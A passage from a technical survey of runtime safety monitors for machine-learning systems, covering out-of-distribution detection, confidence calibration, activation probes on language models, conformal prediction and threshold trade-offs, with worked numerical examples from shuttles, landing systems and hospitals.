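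They then built a harder dataset from mistakes in ImageNet itself. Annotators had given some of its validation photographs one of the 1,000 class labels, although the objects shown belonged to none of those classes. For example, a Denison barb, a small striped fish, was labelled "electric ray". Trained annotators rechecked 2,597 doubtful images and kept 655 that clearly belonged to none of the classes. With EVA02-L and the best detector, 65.0% of these images passed. The AUROC was 84.2%, slightly higher than the 83.3% for the hardest older dataset, where 48.2% had passed. Two datasets with nearly equal AUROCs can therefore have very different pass rates at the threshold a monitor would use.

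These 655 images had already fooled people, so the 65% doesn't predict the result for ordinary foreign inputs. Errors in the older datasets distort the results in the other direction. In a near-OOD set, Krumpl and colleagues found that an image labelled "black olives" showed a pizza with olives on it. "Pizza" is an ImageNet class, so a detector that accepted the image was arguably right.

### Models without a fixed list of classes

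A *vision-language model* such as CLIP learns from pairs of images and captions. One network turns images into vectors, another does the same for text, and training makes the vectors of matching pairs point in similar directions. Users can classify an image by comparing it with any list of names, without retraining the model. Because the model has no fixed list of classes, "unlike the training data" is harder to define, and the model may recognise things that are not on the user's list.

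One method, NegLabel, turns this flexibility into a detector by adding names of things outside the task. For an image x and a name t, let a(x, t) = exp(cos(x, t)/0.01), where cos is the cosine similarity of their vectors. The score is the share of similarity that goes to the task's own names:

s(x) = Σ a(x, own names) / [Σ a(x, own names) + Σ a(x, outside names)]

Suppose the only own name is "electric ray", and its similarity to a photograph of a Denison barb is 0.30. If "Denison barb" is on the outside list with a similarity of 0.32, the score is 1/(1 + e²), or 12%, and the detector flags the image. If "Denison barb" isn't on the list and the closest outside name has a similarity of 0.27, the score is 95% and the image passes.

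Rozumnyi and colleagues measured how much detection depends on the list of outside names. Averaged over eight vision-language models, 74.6% of foreign images passed undetected when the names came from a general dictionary. The figure fell to 58.6% when a language model wrote 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class, and to 13.8% when the list contained the correct names of the foreign objects. The models could largely tell the images apart when given the right names, but to supply those names, an operator would need to know in advance which foreign objects would appear.

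*What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests what each model recognises instead of using the fixed list. The researchers collected images for 560 phrases, such as recent events, fictional objects and unusual viewpoints, and tested 37 vision-language models. A model counts as recognising a phrase if the similarity it computes between the phrase and the image exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set for each model using 2,000 unrelated images. Recognition ranged from 1.3% to 79.8% on the full set of 30,752 images. Newer models weren't always better. The average was 74.6% for models released in 2024 and 72.5% for those released in 2025. These figures depend on the threshold rule, and more than half of the images came from image generators. The tested models compare images with phrases and don't hold conversations. *OODBench* (2026) covers large models that answer questions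 about images, but mainly for familiar categories under changed conditions.

*AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to summarise news that then receives a cooking recipe. Detecting such inputs is harder with text because many detectors expect a classifier with one set of class scores per input, whereas a language model generates text token by token. *AP-OOD* uses learned weights to combine information from the individual tokens into one score, and reports better detection in summarisation and translation.

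Choosing each next token can also be treated as classification, with the vocabulary as the classes. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) uses this view to adapt OOD scores to language models and flag false statements in reasoning tasks. This changes the score's purpose from detecting unfamiliar inputs to detecting false statements, which a model can also make in response to ordinary questions.

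Hodge and colleagues warn that tests of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection may be unreliable for general-purpose models, because their vast training data may already include the supposedly unfamiliar test data. Flehmig and colleagues still propose OOD detection as the first layer of monitoring for AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps. A second layer would show the operator what is happening inside the agent, because an alert about a novel input doesn't reveal whether the agent has handled it. The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiment.

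### Confidence far from the data

In *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away From the Training Data and How to Mitigate the Problem*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) showed why softmax confidence can fail completely on distant inputs. Many networks consist of linear steps and ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region its logits are linear functions of the input.

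Take any input x and multiply all its values by a growing number t. Because there are finitely many regions, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, each logit has the form

zᵢ(tx) = aᵢt + bᵢ

If class 1 has the largest slope aᵢ, its lead over every other class grows without limit and its softmax probability approaches 1. For example, with two classes and a lead of 2t, the top probability is 0.88 at t = 1 and 0.998 at t = 3. The only exceptions are inputs where two classes tie for the largest slope.

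A camera can't produce pixel values that grow without limit, so the theorem doesn't establish what happens in fog. Hein and colleagues also proposed a partial remedy, which is to train the network to give low confidence on noise images and inputs close to them. This can help within the range of real images, but the theorem still applies to the retrained network far enough from the training data. A more direct remedy is to use a score that measures distance from the training data. The results for handwritten digits support this approach. The Mahalanobis distance separated the digits from photographs almost perfectly, while the energy score ranked most of the digits as more familiar than the photographs.

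### High likelihood for foreign images

A *generative model* learns the distribution of the training images, so its likelihood p(x) can serve as the score, and images with low values can be flagged. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to such photographs. Flagging low likelihoods would therefore miss the house numbers.

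The likelihood of a continuous input is a probability density, and the input with the highest density can be very atypical. Suppose a colour image consists of 3,072 independent numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The log density is a constant minus half the sum of the squares. That sum is about 3,072 for a typical image and zero for a uniform grey one, so the grey image has a log density about 1,536 higher, even though the distribution would almost never produce it. Smooth, simple images from outside the training data can get high densities in a similar way.

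Developers can flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. In the example, the log density normally varies by only about 39 either way, so the grey image would clearly stand out. This check still misses a foreign image whose likelihood happens to be ordinary. Developers can also divide the likelihood by that of a second model that has learned only general image statistics, which largely cancels the advantage of simple images. A third option is to stop using likelihood altogether. Flehmig and colleagues describe LMD, which hides part of an image and has a generative model fill it in. If the model has learned only familiar images, its repair of a foreign image should fit poorly.

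### When no method can learn the difference

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked a more general question in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* The learning method they consider is trained only on labelled in-distribution (ID) examples. It succeeds if, as the number of examples grows, its average error on a mixture of ID and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs approaches the lowest error that any detector in its family can achieve. This must hold for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration.

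They proved that this is impossible in general when the ID and OOD distributions overlap. The reason is fairly intuitive. Suppose the same blurred image can come from the light mist in the shuttle's tests or from untested fog. Let π be the share of foreign inputs in operation, and let f_in and f_out be the densities of the two kinds of input. The fewest errors result from flagging x when

π f_out(x) > (1 − π) f_in(x)

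The training data contain information about f_in but none about π or f_out. The best decision is to accept the blurred image on a route where fog is rare and to flag it on a foggy route. The training data are the same in both cases, so the method builds the same detector, which must make the wrong decision about the image on one of the routes.

Fang and colleagues proved another impossibility result for distributions that don't overlap, which applies when there are infinitely many possible inputs and the detectors have limited complexity, as any fixed network does. They also proved that detection is possible in some cases, such as when the number of possible inputs is finite and the family of detectors is rich enough. Digital images are finite in number, but there are 256³⁰⁷² possible colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, so that result is of little practical use.

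A detector can also be useful without meeting the strict requirement. A shuttle doesn't face every imaginable distribution, and a method can do well on the foreign inputs that actually occur without a guarantee for all the others. Developers can also add examples of foreign inputs or their names, so that the assumption that training includes only familiar data no longer holds. The correct outside names had this effect in the tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues.

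Such extra knowledge can make detection worse if it covers the wrong inputs. Krumpl and colleagues tested an older method that uses sample out-of-distribution (OOD) images to decide how much weight to give each layer of the network. It had the best average on the medical tests, at 98.4%, but scored only 54.4% on ImageNet-1k. The learned weights varied greatly with the OOD images the developers supplied.

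### What safety engineers ask of a detector

Hodge and colleagues consider "a robust OOD detector" too vague to be a testable requirement, and suggest specifying a maximum false positive rate at a stated true positive rate. For example, a shuttle's detector might have to flag at least 95% of images from untested fog and at most 1% of those from tested conditions. The detector should ideally output a degree of uncertainty along with its yes-or-no decision, and the requirement should be based on what the whole vehicle does after a flag. In safety-critical uses, they consider a low rate of accepted OOD inputs more important than a high AUROC, although too many false alarms slow the system and erode the operator's trust.

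Hodge and colleagues criticise papers that treat "in-distribution" as if it meant "safe". A system may still handle an unfamiliar input correctly. In one of their examples, a robot learns to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings and then enters one with black ceilings. A general detector may raise an alarm even though ceiling colour doesn't affect the task. Ideally, a detector would respond only to changes that affect the task, and they list building such a detector as an open challenge.

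A monitor must also detect both sudden and gradual changes. If the lights fail in a warehouse, a robot needs an immediate warning based on one or a few images. On a farm, plants grow a little each day, so conditions can move far from the training data without any single image looking unusual. Detecting this gradual change requires comparing groups of images collected over time.

Very few of the papers in the review report how long their detectors take, and even fewer give the worst case, which matters most for a moving vehicle. Krumpl and colleagues do report that PRISM adds less than 1% to the network's running time when it processes at least 16 images together. But a shuttle must respond to each frame as it arrives, so it can't wait for 16, and an average doesn't show how long the slowest frame could take.

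The York review also distinguishes *filters*, which are part of the model they check, from *wrappers*, which use a second algorithm around it. A filter is efficient, but its performance depends closely on the model's. A wrapper can be more independent, depending on its inputs. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores are calculated separately, but from the network's own features. If the network gives a horse and a cyclist nearly the same features, both distances will be small, and the detector will accept the horse for the same reason that the network misclassifies it.

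## Reading trouble from the model's internal activity and outputs

A detector that accepts a horse as familiar has failed, but the operator's real concern is that the network called it a cyclist. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should aim at the model's errors directly. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

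D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

Here Ω(x) is the true answer for the input x. An input outside this set is *out of model scope*. The definition mentions neither the training data nor the operating conditions, and it applies to one particular model. If engineers retrain the shuttle's network, the network's scope changes even if the shuttle's ODD stays the same.

Determining the scope requires the true answers, which aren't available while a system is running. Developers can still determine it on labelled test data, which is enough to evaluate a monitor.

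Guérin and colleagues illustrate the difference between detecting unfamiliar images and detecting errors with small photographs in ten classes, which they brighten in steps. Their network classifies 93.7% of the originals correctly, 80.4% at the first step, 55.2% at the next and 37.9% at the last. It's unclear at which step the images become "unfamiliar". Suppose we choose the first step and build a perfect out-of-distribution detector for it. Given 1,000 originals and 1,000 images brightened by one step, the detector flags all the brightened images and none of the originals. It catches 196 errors but also rejects 804 correct answers, and it misses the 63 errors among the originals, which are 24% of all 259 errors.

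The full experiment simulated such a perfect detector on 27 sets of foreign or altered images, with two networks each. On images with new content, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, but it discarded no correct answers, since a network can't be correct about a class it doesn't have. On images with changed appearance, it missed more errors and also discarded many correct answers. These shares depend on the proportion of familiar images in the test, so they don't predict the miss rate of a deployed system. But errors on familiar images are common even in good models. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) cite an accuracy of about 91% for the best ImageNet classifier on the standard test images in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*.

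Dario and colleagues classify every monitor that reads a model's internal values or outputs as an out-of-model-scope monitor, including most of the distance and energy scores. They note that an odd internal value can come from an odd input or from the model mishandling an ordinary one. The monitor doesn't show which, so the operator still has to find out whether to clean the lens or retrain the network.

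### Boxes around normal activity

A simple way to monitor internal values is to record each neuron's range when the network classifies correctly. In the method from *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019), developers run the training images through the trained network and keep those it gets right. They store the values at a layer near the output, divide each class's values into clusters, and record each neuron's minimum and maximum in each cluster. These ranges define a box for each cluster, with one dimension per neuron. While the system runs, the monitor accepts a prediction if the current values lie inside one of the boxes for the predicted class.

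Their small example has a layer with two neurons and nine training inputs. The four inputs of class A produce the values (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The five of class B produce (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39). With one cluster per class, the boxes are:

| Class | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 to 0.52 | 0.45 to 0.51 |
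| B | 0 to 0.04 | 0.27 to 0.39 |

Suppose a new input produces (0.03, 0.45) and the network labels it B. The second value is too high for B's box, so the monitor flags the input. Another input produces (0.31, 0.50) and is labeled A. The monitor accepts it, although that corner of A's box contains no training example. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that an input can produce values inside a class's box without belonging to the class. Clustering helps because several small boxes enclose less empty space than one large box.

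Leaving out misclassified training images also keeps the boxes tight. Suppose a tenth training input belongs to class B, but the network labels it A and produces (0.45, 0.46). Including it would raise the upper limits of B's box to 0.45 and 0.46, making the box overlap A's. Across all the scenarios Guérin and colleagues tested, leaving out the misclassified images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%. Either way, about 68% of the flagged answers were wrong, so roughly one flag in three rejected a correct answer.

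False alarms are hard to avoid with many neurons. If n training values and a new one come from the same source, the new value has a 2/(n + 1) chance of being the largest or smallest, and so of falling outside the recorded range. With 999 examples, that chance is 0.2% for one neuron. If a layer had 84 neurons that varied independently, the chance of at least one value falling outside its range would be about 15%. Real neurons vary together, which lowers the figure, but small clusters of training examples raise it. Henzinger and colleagues enlarged their boxes by 10% for a set of traffic signs with few training images per class, though larger boxes also let more errors through.

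A more recent version replaces the yes-or-no answer with a score. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) counts how many values fall outside the best-fitting box, so (0.03, 0.45) would score 1 out of 2. It also monitors earlier layers of the network. One variant reached an AUROC of 95.1% on far-OOD images with ImageNet-1k as the familiar data, but only 78.6% on near-OOD ones. These figures measure how well it separates foreign images from familiar ones, not how many of the network's errors it would catch.

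### Disagreement between networks

An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained for the same task, usually on the same data but from different random starting values. The system averages their probabilities, and a monitor can also measure how much those probabilities differ. For example, five networks might judge whether a shape is a pedestrian. If all five give a probability of 0.6, the average is 0.6. If three give 0.9, one gives 0.2 and one gives 0.1, the average is still 0.6, but the networks disagree.

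One measure of the difference uses entropy, which is highest when a probability is 0.5 and zero when it is 0 or 1:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The disagreement between M networks is the entropy of their average probability minus the average of their entropies:

D = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

D is 0.97 − 0.97 = 0 bits for the first image and 0.97 − 0.52 = 0.45 bits for the second. A high D suggests that the training data did not determine the answer, so it depended on chance differences in training. If D is zero and the average is 0.6, all the networks give ambiguous outputs for the image.

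Five networks need about five times the computation of one. *Monte Carlo dropout* requires training and storing only one. Dropout randomly switches off some neurons at each training step so that the network doesn't depend too much on a few of them. The monitor leaves dropout on during operation, runs the same image perhaps 20 times, and treats the results as an ensemble. Each image still requires all of those runs, and they share one set of weights.

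Neither technique detects errors that the networks share. If the training images contained nobody pushing a bicycle, all five networks might miss such a person, and their disagreement would be zero.

### Prediction sets with a guarantee

*Conformal prediction* replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. In the simplest version, developers hold back n labelled examples from training. For each, they calculate a score of 1 − p(true class), which is high when the network gave the true class a low probability. For the set to contain the true class at least 90% of the time, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 examples, that is the 90th score. If it is 0.7, the set for each new input contains every class to which the network gives a probability of at least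 0.3.

The reason for the guarantee is short. If the 99 examples and the new input come from the same source in random order, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the true class. In general, for a chosen error rate α,

P(true class is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

This holds for any network, though a bad one produces large sets. A monitor could flag every input whose set doesn't contain exactly one class.

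The guarantee is an average over all inputs. A shuttle might drive in clear weather 90% of the time and in mist the other 10%. If 94% of its sets are correct in clear weather and only 54% in mist, the average is 90% and the guarantee holds, but the errors in mist could endanger someone crossing the road. A set with a single class can also be wrong, and the monitor would not flag it.

The proof also depends on the examples being *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the old and new examples together is equally likely. A shift breaks this assumption. If developers collected the 99 examples on clear days and fog arrives, the new scores tend to be higher than the old ones, so a new score is no longer equally likely to fall at each place in the ranking. Suppose the true class gets a probability below 0.3 in 40% of foggy frames. The sets then contain it only 60% of the time, while the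 system still reports 90%. Recalibrating on foggy examples would restore the guarantee for fog, but somebody would have to collect and label them first.

### Consistency over time

A person walking at 1.5 metres a second moves 15 centimetres between frames taken a tenth of a second apart. If a pedestrian's position jumps three metres between frames, or the label alternates between "bicycle" and "unknown", something is probably wrong, and software can detect this without having the correct answer to compare against. The changing labels before the Tempe collision were such a sign.

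*Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) proposes checks on three timescales. The first checks whether the current output is within its permitted range. The second checks recent outputs for oscillations, which only become visible over several readings. The third extends the current trend to predict whether the output will soon leave its range. Kaakai and Raffi argue that well-designed systems can usually survive a single wrong output, but an error that persists has time to coincide with another failure.

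Their published test covers only checks on the present, while the checks on oscillation and trend were still in development. A factory model for Renault inspects photographs of welds, and a monitor flags images that are too dark, too bright or blurred. LNE, an independent French laboratory, tested the monitor on 11,000 images. The monitor caught 90% to 100% of the badly degraded images, depending on the type of degradation, but only 68% to 79% of its alarms were justified. LNE judged the alarms by how degraded the images were, not by whether the model was wrong about the weld.

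Consistency checks also need time, and a shuttle moving at 20 kilometres an hour travels 5.6 metres while the monitor collects a second of frames. The checks can't detect a steady error, such as the network labelling a mural as a bus in every frame, because the output is consistent. A stuck image buffer that keeps delivering the same frame produces identical outputs, so the monitor also needs a rule against outputs that never change.

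### Internal features in a landing system

Box monitors can show that a neuron is outside its usual range, but not what that means. In its guidance, EASA also asks for monitoring of how a system represents its situation internally. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, try to monitor this with features that a person can recognise.

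The network finds the four corners of a runway in an image, and other software can use them to calculate the aircraft's position. A runway several kilometres away may be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres. The network divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. A simple final step calculates the corners from these descriptions.

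The team used an algorithm called K-SVD to find 512 directions, or *atoms*, in the space of patch descriptions. It approximates each description z as a weighted sum of at most eight atoms:

z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x₅₁₂d₅₁₂

where d₁ to d₅₁₂ are the atoms and at least 504 of the weights are zero. This captured over 90% of the variation in a sample of descriptions. When the team looked at the patches with the largest weights, some atoms responded to runway edges and threshold markings, and others to textures or rendering artefacts.

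To sort the atoms without human judgment, the team compared how often each one was active in patches from four image sources with different visual styles. An atom that is active in 10%, 11%, 9% and 10% of patches from the four sources probably responds to the runway scene itself. An atom with rates of 36%, 2%, 1% and 1% probably responds to the style of a single source. The team divided the standard deviation of each atom's four rates by their mean, which gives 0.07 for the first atom and 1.5 for the second. They labelled the half of the atoms with the lower values "content" and the other half "style".

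The share of reliance that fell on content atoms didn't distinguish the network from a weaker one trained from scratch. Reliance here means how strongly each atom affects the final step on average. The share was about 82% for the first network, which had a median error of 1.9 pixels, and 80% for the weaker one, which had a median error of 3.2 pixels.

The monitor itself checks which atoms are active in a summary of the whole image. If aⱼ is 1 when atom j is active and 0 otherwise, the estimated probability that the network can do its task is

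p = σ(b + Σⱼ βⱼaⱼ)

where σ converts any number into a probability. The team required b to be zero or negative and every βⱼ to be zero or positive. With no relevant atoms active, the monitor therefore leans towards rejection, and each active atom can only raise the probability. A penalty on the size of the βⱼ set most of them to zero. In one version, 34 atoms remained, 78% of them content atoms, and the AUROC was 0.96.

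The monitor only had to reject crops with all four runway corners out of view. It learned to detect a missing runway, which is useful but much easier than detecting a wrong answer. Every image with the runway in view counted as acceptable, even though the network's average error was above 1.9 pixels on half of them. Valentin and colleagues call the rejected inputs "out-of-model-scope", but this doesn't match Guérin and colleagues' definition, because nobody compared the monitor's decisions with the network's errors.

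The method also depends on the four image sources. If all of them show clear skies, the method will treat an atom that responds to clear skies as content. The team tested only one task and one type of network, and they haven't yet shown that the atoms stay the same when the network is retrained. The main benefit is that an engineer can see which features were missing when the monitor rejected an image.

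### Uncertainty in a language model's answers

One obstacle with language models is that they can express the same answer in many ways. Suppose a hospital's model has to state how long a patient should take an antibiotic, and the software generates ten answers with some randomness. Five answers of "seven days" and five of "one week" differ only in wording, while five of "seven days" and five of "ten days" are conflicting instructions.

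*Semantic entropy* measures only the variation in meaning. A second model groups answers that imply each other, and the software calculates

H = −Σ_C p(C) log₂ p(C)

where p(C) is the share of answers in group C. The first case has one group and an entropy of 0 bits. The second has two equal groups and an entropy of 1 bit. An entropy based on wording would be 1 bit in both cases.

Measuring the entropy of a model's answers requires many answers to each question and a reliable way of grouping them. It detects answers that the model seems to make up anew each time, but misses errors that the model repeats. If the model has learned a wrong dose and gives it in every answer, the entropy is zero.

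A *probe* is much cheaper, since it needs only one run. It is a small classifier that reads the model's hidden activations, the lists of numbers h that the model computes between its input and its output. Developers run the model on questions with known answers, record h and whether the model was right, and fit the weights w and the constant b in

p(correct) = σ(w · h + b)

A probe needs access to the model's activations. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model has that access, but one that uses a model over the internet usually doesn't. Unlike a model's statements about its own confidence, a probe's output doesn't depend on what the model writes.

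Some probes are already useful on familiar tasks. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) tested them on an AI agent that has to decide when to call an outside tool. In 760 recorded episodes, the agent failed to call a tool in 34.2% of the steps that needed one. A probe flagged about 75.5% of these omissions before the agent acted, which left unflagged omissions in about 8% of the steps that needed a tool. The episodes came from the same collection as the probe's training data, so this result applies to familiar conditions.

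### Probes on new subjects

The hospital's developers might train a probe on general-knowledge questions, because these have known answers, and then use it on discharge letters. Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest this is risky.

Probes seem to work across closely related tasks. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a probe trained on school mathematics problems worked almost as well on olympiad problems as a probe trained on olympiad problems, and transfer in the other direction was only slightly worse. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), a probe trained on trivia questions predicted success on most other datasets better than methods that saw only the question, but neither the probe nor those methods could predict success on school arithmetic.

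Probes become less reliable when the task changes more. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes on questions that invite common misconceptions and tested them on science questions, common-sense questions and factual claims. Across eight models, the AUROC ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing. Probes trained separately on each of these datasets did much better, so the activations did contain information about correctness, but in different directions for different tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also found little similarity between probes for different tasks. If correct answers to one task shift the activations along a direction v, a probe with weights w detects the shift only through w · v, which is zero when w and v are at right angles.

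A probe may also learn something other than truth. Marks and Tegmark had found directions in models' activations that separate true statements from false ones. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared their results with those of a simple classifier that used only the wording of the statements. After training on statements that one number is larger than another, this classifier got every "smaller than" statement wrong. It had presumably linked certain numbers in certain positions with "true", a rule that reverses when "larger" becomes "smaller". The original probe on a model with 13 billion parameters got only 7% of these statements right, so it had probably learned much the same pattern. On a model with 70 billion parameters, the figure was 55%, about the same as guessing.

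More varied training data can improve transfer. When *The Confidence Manifold* trained on several datasets together and tested on one left out, the average AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.85 for Qwen2-1.5B but stayed at 0.50 for the much older GPT-2. By contrast, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* found that combining several probes didn't make transfer reliable.

How well probes work on new datasets also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes with the simple strategy of always predicting the more common outcome. On a Llama model, the probes beat this strategy by 18.9 percentage points on the dataset used for training and by 15.2 points on other datasets. On Gemma and Qwen models, probes applied to other datasets did worse than the simple strategy on average.

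A model's settings can weaken a probe. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used a model's activations from before it starts its answer to predict whether the answer will be right. When GPT-OSS-20B used high reasoning effort, a linear probe had an AUROC of only 0.64, while a small neural network using the same activations reached 0.76. An operator who raises the reasoning effort may therefore need a different probe.

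The hospital's safest course is to label a sample of its own discharge summaries and test the probe on them, with the model and settings it intends to use. It would need to repeat the test when any of these changes.

### Confidence as conditions get worse

Many of these monitors end in a probability, which the operator may see as a percentage. The percentage is *calibrated* if, for example, the system is right in 80% of the cases where it reports 80%. The usual measure of failure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Developers sort N predictions into groups by confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

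ECE = Σ_g (n_g / N) · |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Suppose a system makes 1,000 predictions. It reports 90% confidence for 600 of them and gets 540 (90%) right. It reports 60% confidence for the other 400 and gets 200 (50%) right. Confidence matches accuracy in the first group and exceeds it by 10 points in the second, which contains 40% of the predictions, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04.

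The standard correction is *temperature scaling*, which divides all the class scores by a constant T before the softmax step. If there are two classes and one scores 2 points higher, its probability is 0.88. Dividing by T = 2 halves the lead and lowers the probability to 0.73 without changing the predicted class. Developers choose T on held-back data, usually from the same conditions as the training data. Because T then stays fixed, the method does not lower the reported confidence when accuracy falls, for example in fog.

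According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), a large 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues found that corrections of this kind fell short under shift, while ensembles stayed better calibrated. Later work supports the finding on corrections more clearly than the one on ensembles. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that such corrections helped image classifiers under mild corruption, but under severe shift could leave them worse calibrated than no correction. This could happen if a model is too cautious on clean images, because the correction raises its confidence and the shift then lowers its accuracy. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) notes conflicting evidence on ensembles, including studies in which an ensemble was no better calibrated than its members.

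*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite images under increasing levels of cloud. For one model at the third level, temperature scaling barely changed the ECE (0.400 before, 0.403 after), so confidence and accuracy still differed by about 40 points on average. For another model, an ensemble lowered the ECE by 0.009 at the first level and 0.026 at the third, but raised it by 0.027 at the fifth. A Gaussian process output layer roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy. None of the corrections fitted to clear images solved the problem, so developers have to build that layer into the system and test it on cloudy images.

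## Setting thresholds and counting missed errors and false alarms

Suppose a system handles 10,000 inputs a day, and 50 of them lie outside its validated envelope. Its monitor catches 90% of those 50 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,950. It raises about 540 alarms a day, of which 45, or roughly one in twelve, are real. The absence of an alarm is much more reliable in this example, since only 5 of the roughly 9,460 inputs that raise no alarm are missed detections.

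Let π be the share of inputs outside the envelope, r the share of those that the monitor flags, and a the share of the remaining inputs that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are real, called the *precision*, is then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)a)

To make half the alarms real without catching fewer cases, the developers would have to cut a from 5% to about 0.45%.

The value of π depends on where the monitor is used, and test sets often overstate it because developers fill them with failures. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a detector on 165 recorded runs of AI agents, 144 of which had failed. The detector's precision was 97% to 99%. At a threshold where it catches 63.2% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of successes, the formula gives a precision of 25% if one run in 20 fails, and 6% if one in 100 does.

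*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured such a drop. One detector had an average precision of 95.5% on two datasets in which at least 82% of the items were positive. On a third dataset, where 10.5% were positive, its precision was 18.3%. The formula had predicted 17.7%.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose the monitor gives every input a suspicion score, and flags scores above a threshold. For simplicity, let the scores of ordinary inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let those of inputs outside the envelope follow the same curve with mean 2.93. A threshold of 1.64 then produces the monitor described above. Other thresholds give these daily results:

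| Threshold | Caught, of 50 | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 49 | 1 | about 1,910 | 2.5% |
| 1.64 | 45 | 5 | about 500 | 8% |
| 2.33 | 36 | 14 | about 100 | 27% |
| 3.09 | 22 | 28 | about 10 | 69% |

Catching the last few missed cases adds many false alarms. Lowering the threshold from 1.64 to 0.87 catches four more cases a day and adds about 1,400 false alarms. The AUROC is 98% in every row, so, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out, an operator can't choose a detector by AUROC alone.

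Only a better score can reduce both kinds of error at once. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) shows this limit in a system that detects abnormal tissue on microscope slides. The developers wanted almost no missed detections, but settled for thresholds that missed at most 0.25% on their validation data because lower miss rates produced too many false alarms. Each false alarm takes some of a pathologist's time, but the developers judged the total workload still lower than checking every slide by hand.

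### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

A monitor can catch many errors and still make a system worse, for example by stopping a shuttle at every corner. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that separate its benefits from its costs. In the simplest version, each measure is a share of all inputs:

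- *Safety gain* (SG): the model is wrong and the monitor rejects its output.
- *Residual hazard* (RH): the model is wrong and the monitor accepts its output.
- *Availability cost* (AC): the model is right and the monitor rejects its output.

SG and RH always add up to the model's own error rate. Suppose a network is wrong on 200 of 1,000 images, and the monitor rejects 100 of those errors and 80 correct answers. Then SG is 0.10, RH is 0.10 and AC is 0.08.

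The general definitions cover an output's consequences over the rest of a journey. SG is the safety gained by adding a monitor to the system, RH is the remaining gap in safety compared with a perfect model, and AC is the loss of progress on the task. The two versions can give very different results.

Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that brakes when its network detects a pedestrian in its path or when its monitor raises an alarm. They ran 53 simulations of 220 frames each, with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun flare. The monitor scored well when judged frame by frame, with a safety gain (SG) of 0.187, a residual hazard (RH) of 0.060 and an availability cost (AC) of 0.065. Without the monitor, accidents would have happened in 15% of the runs. The monitor prevented only half of them, and it reduced the car's driving time so much that AC rose to 0.800. In this simulation an alarm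 stops the car for the rest of the run, so one false alarm removes all the remaining driving time. Even a 1% chance of a false alarm per frame, independent of the other frames, would stop the car after 100 frames on average.

A false alarm can also be dangerous. In another test, a drone had to choose an emergency landing zone, and the monitor could reject proposed zones. The monitor caught most of the unsafe zones when each zone was scored separately (SG 0.805, RH 0.195). SG fell to 0.108 and RH rose to 0.212 when the scoring was based on where the drone would finally land, because rejecting a good zone may leave only worse ones.

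### Three monitors on a runway approach

Dario and colleagues used the simple version of these measures to compare monitors of operating conditions, inputs and internal features on one task, finding a runway in an image taken during landing.

Their ODD centres on a "landing cone". The aircraft must be 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway along its track (about 150 metres to 5.6 kilometres), on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and within 4 degrees either side of the runway's direction. Roll and yaw must stay within ±10 degrees, and pitch between −8 and 0 degrees. The written ODD also requires clear daylight, no fog or rain, and a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, but the monitor checks only the cone because the dataset has no weather information.

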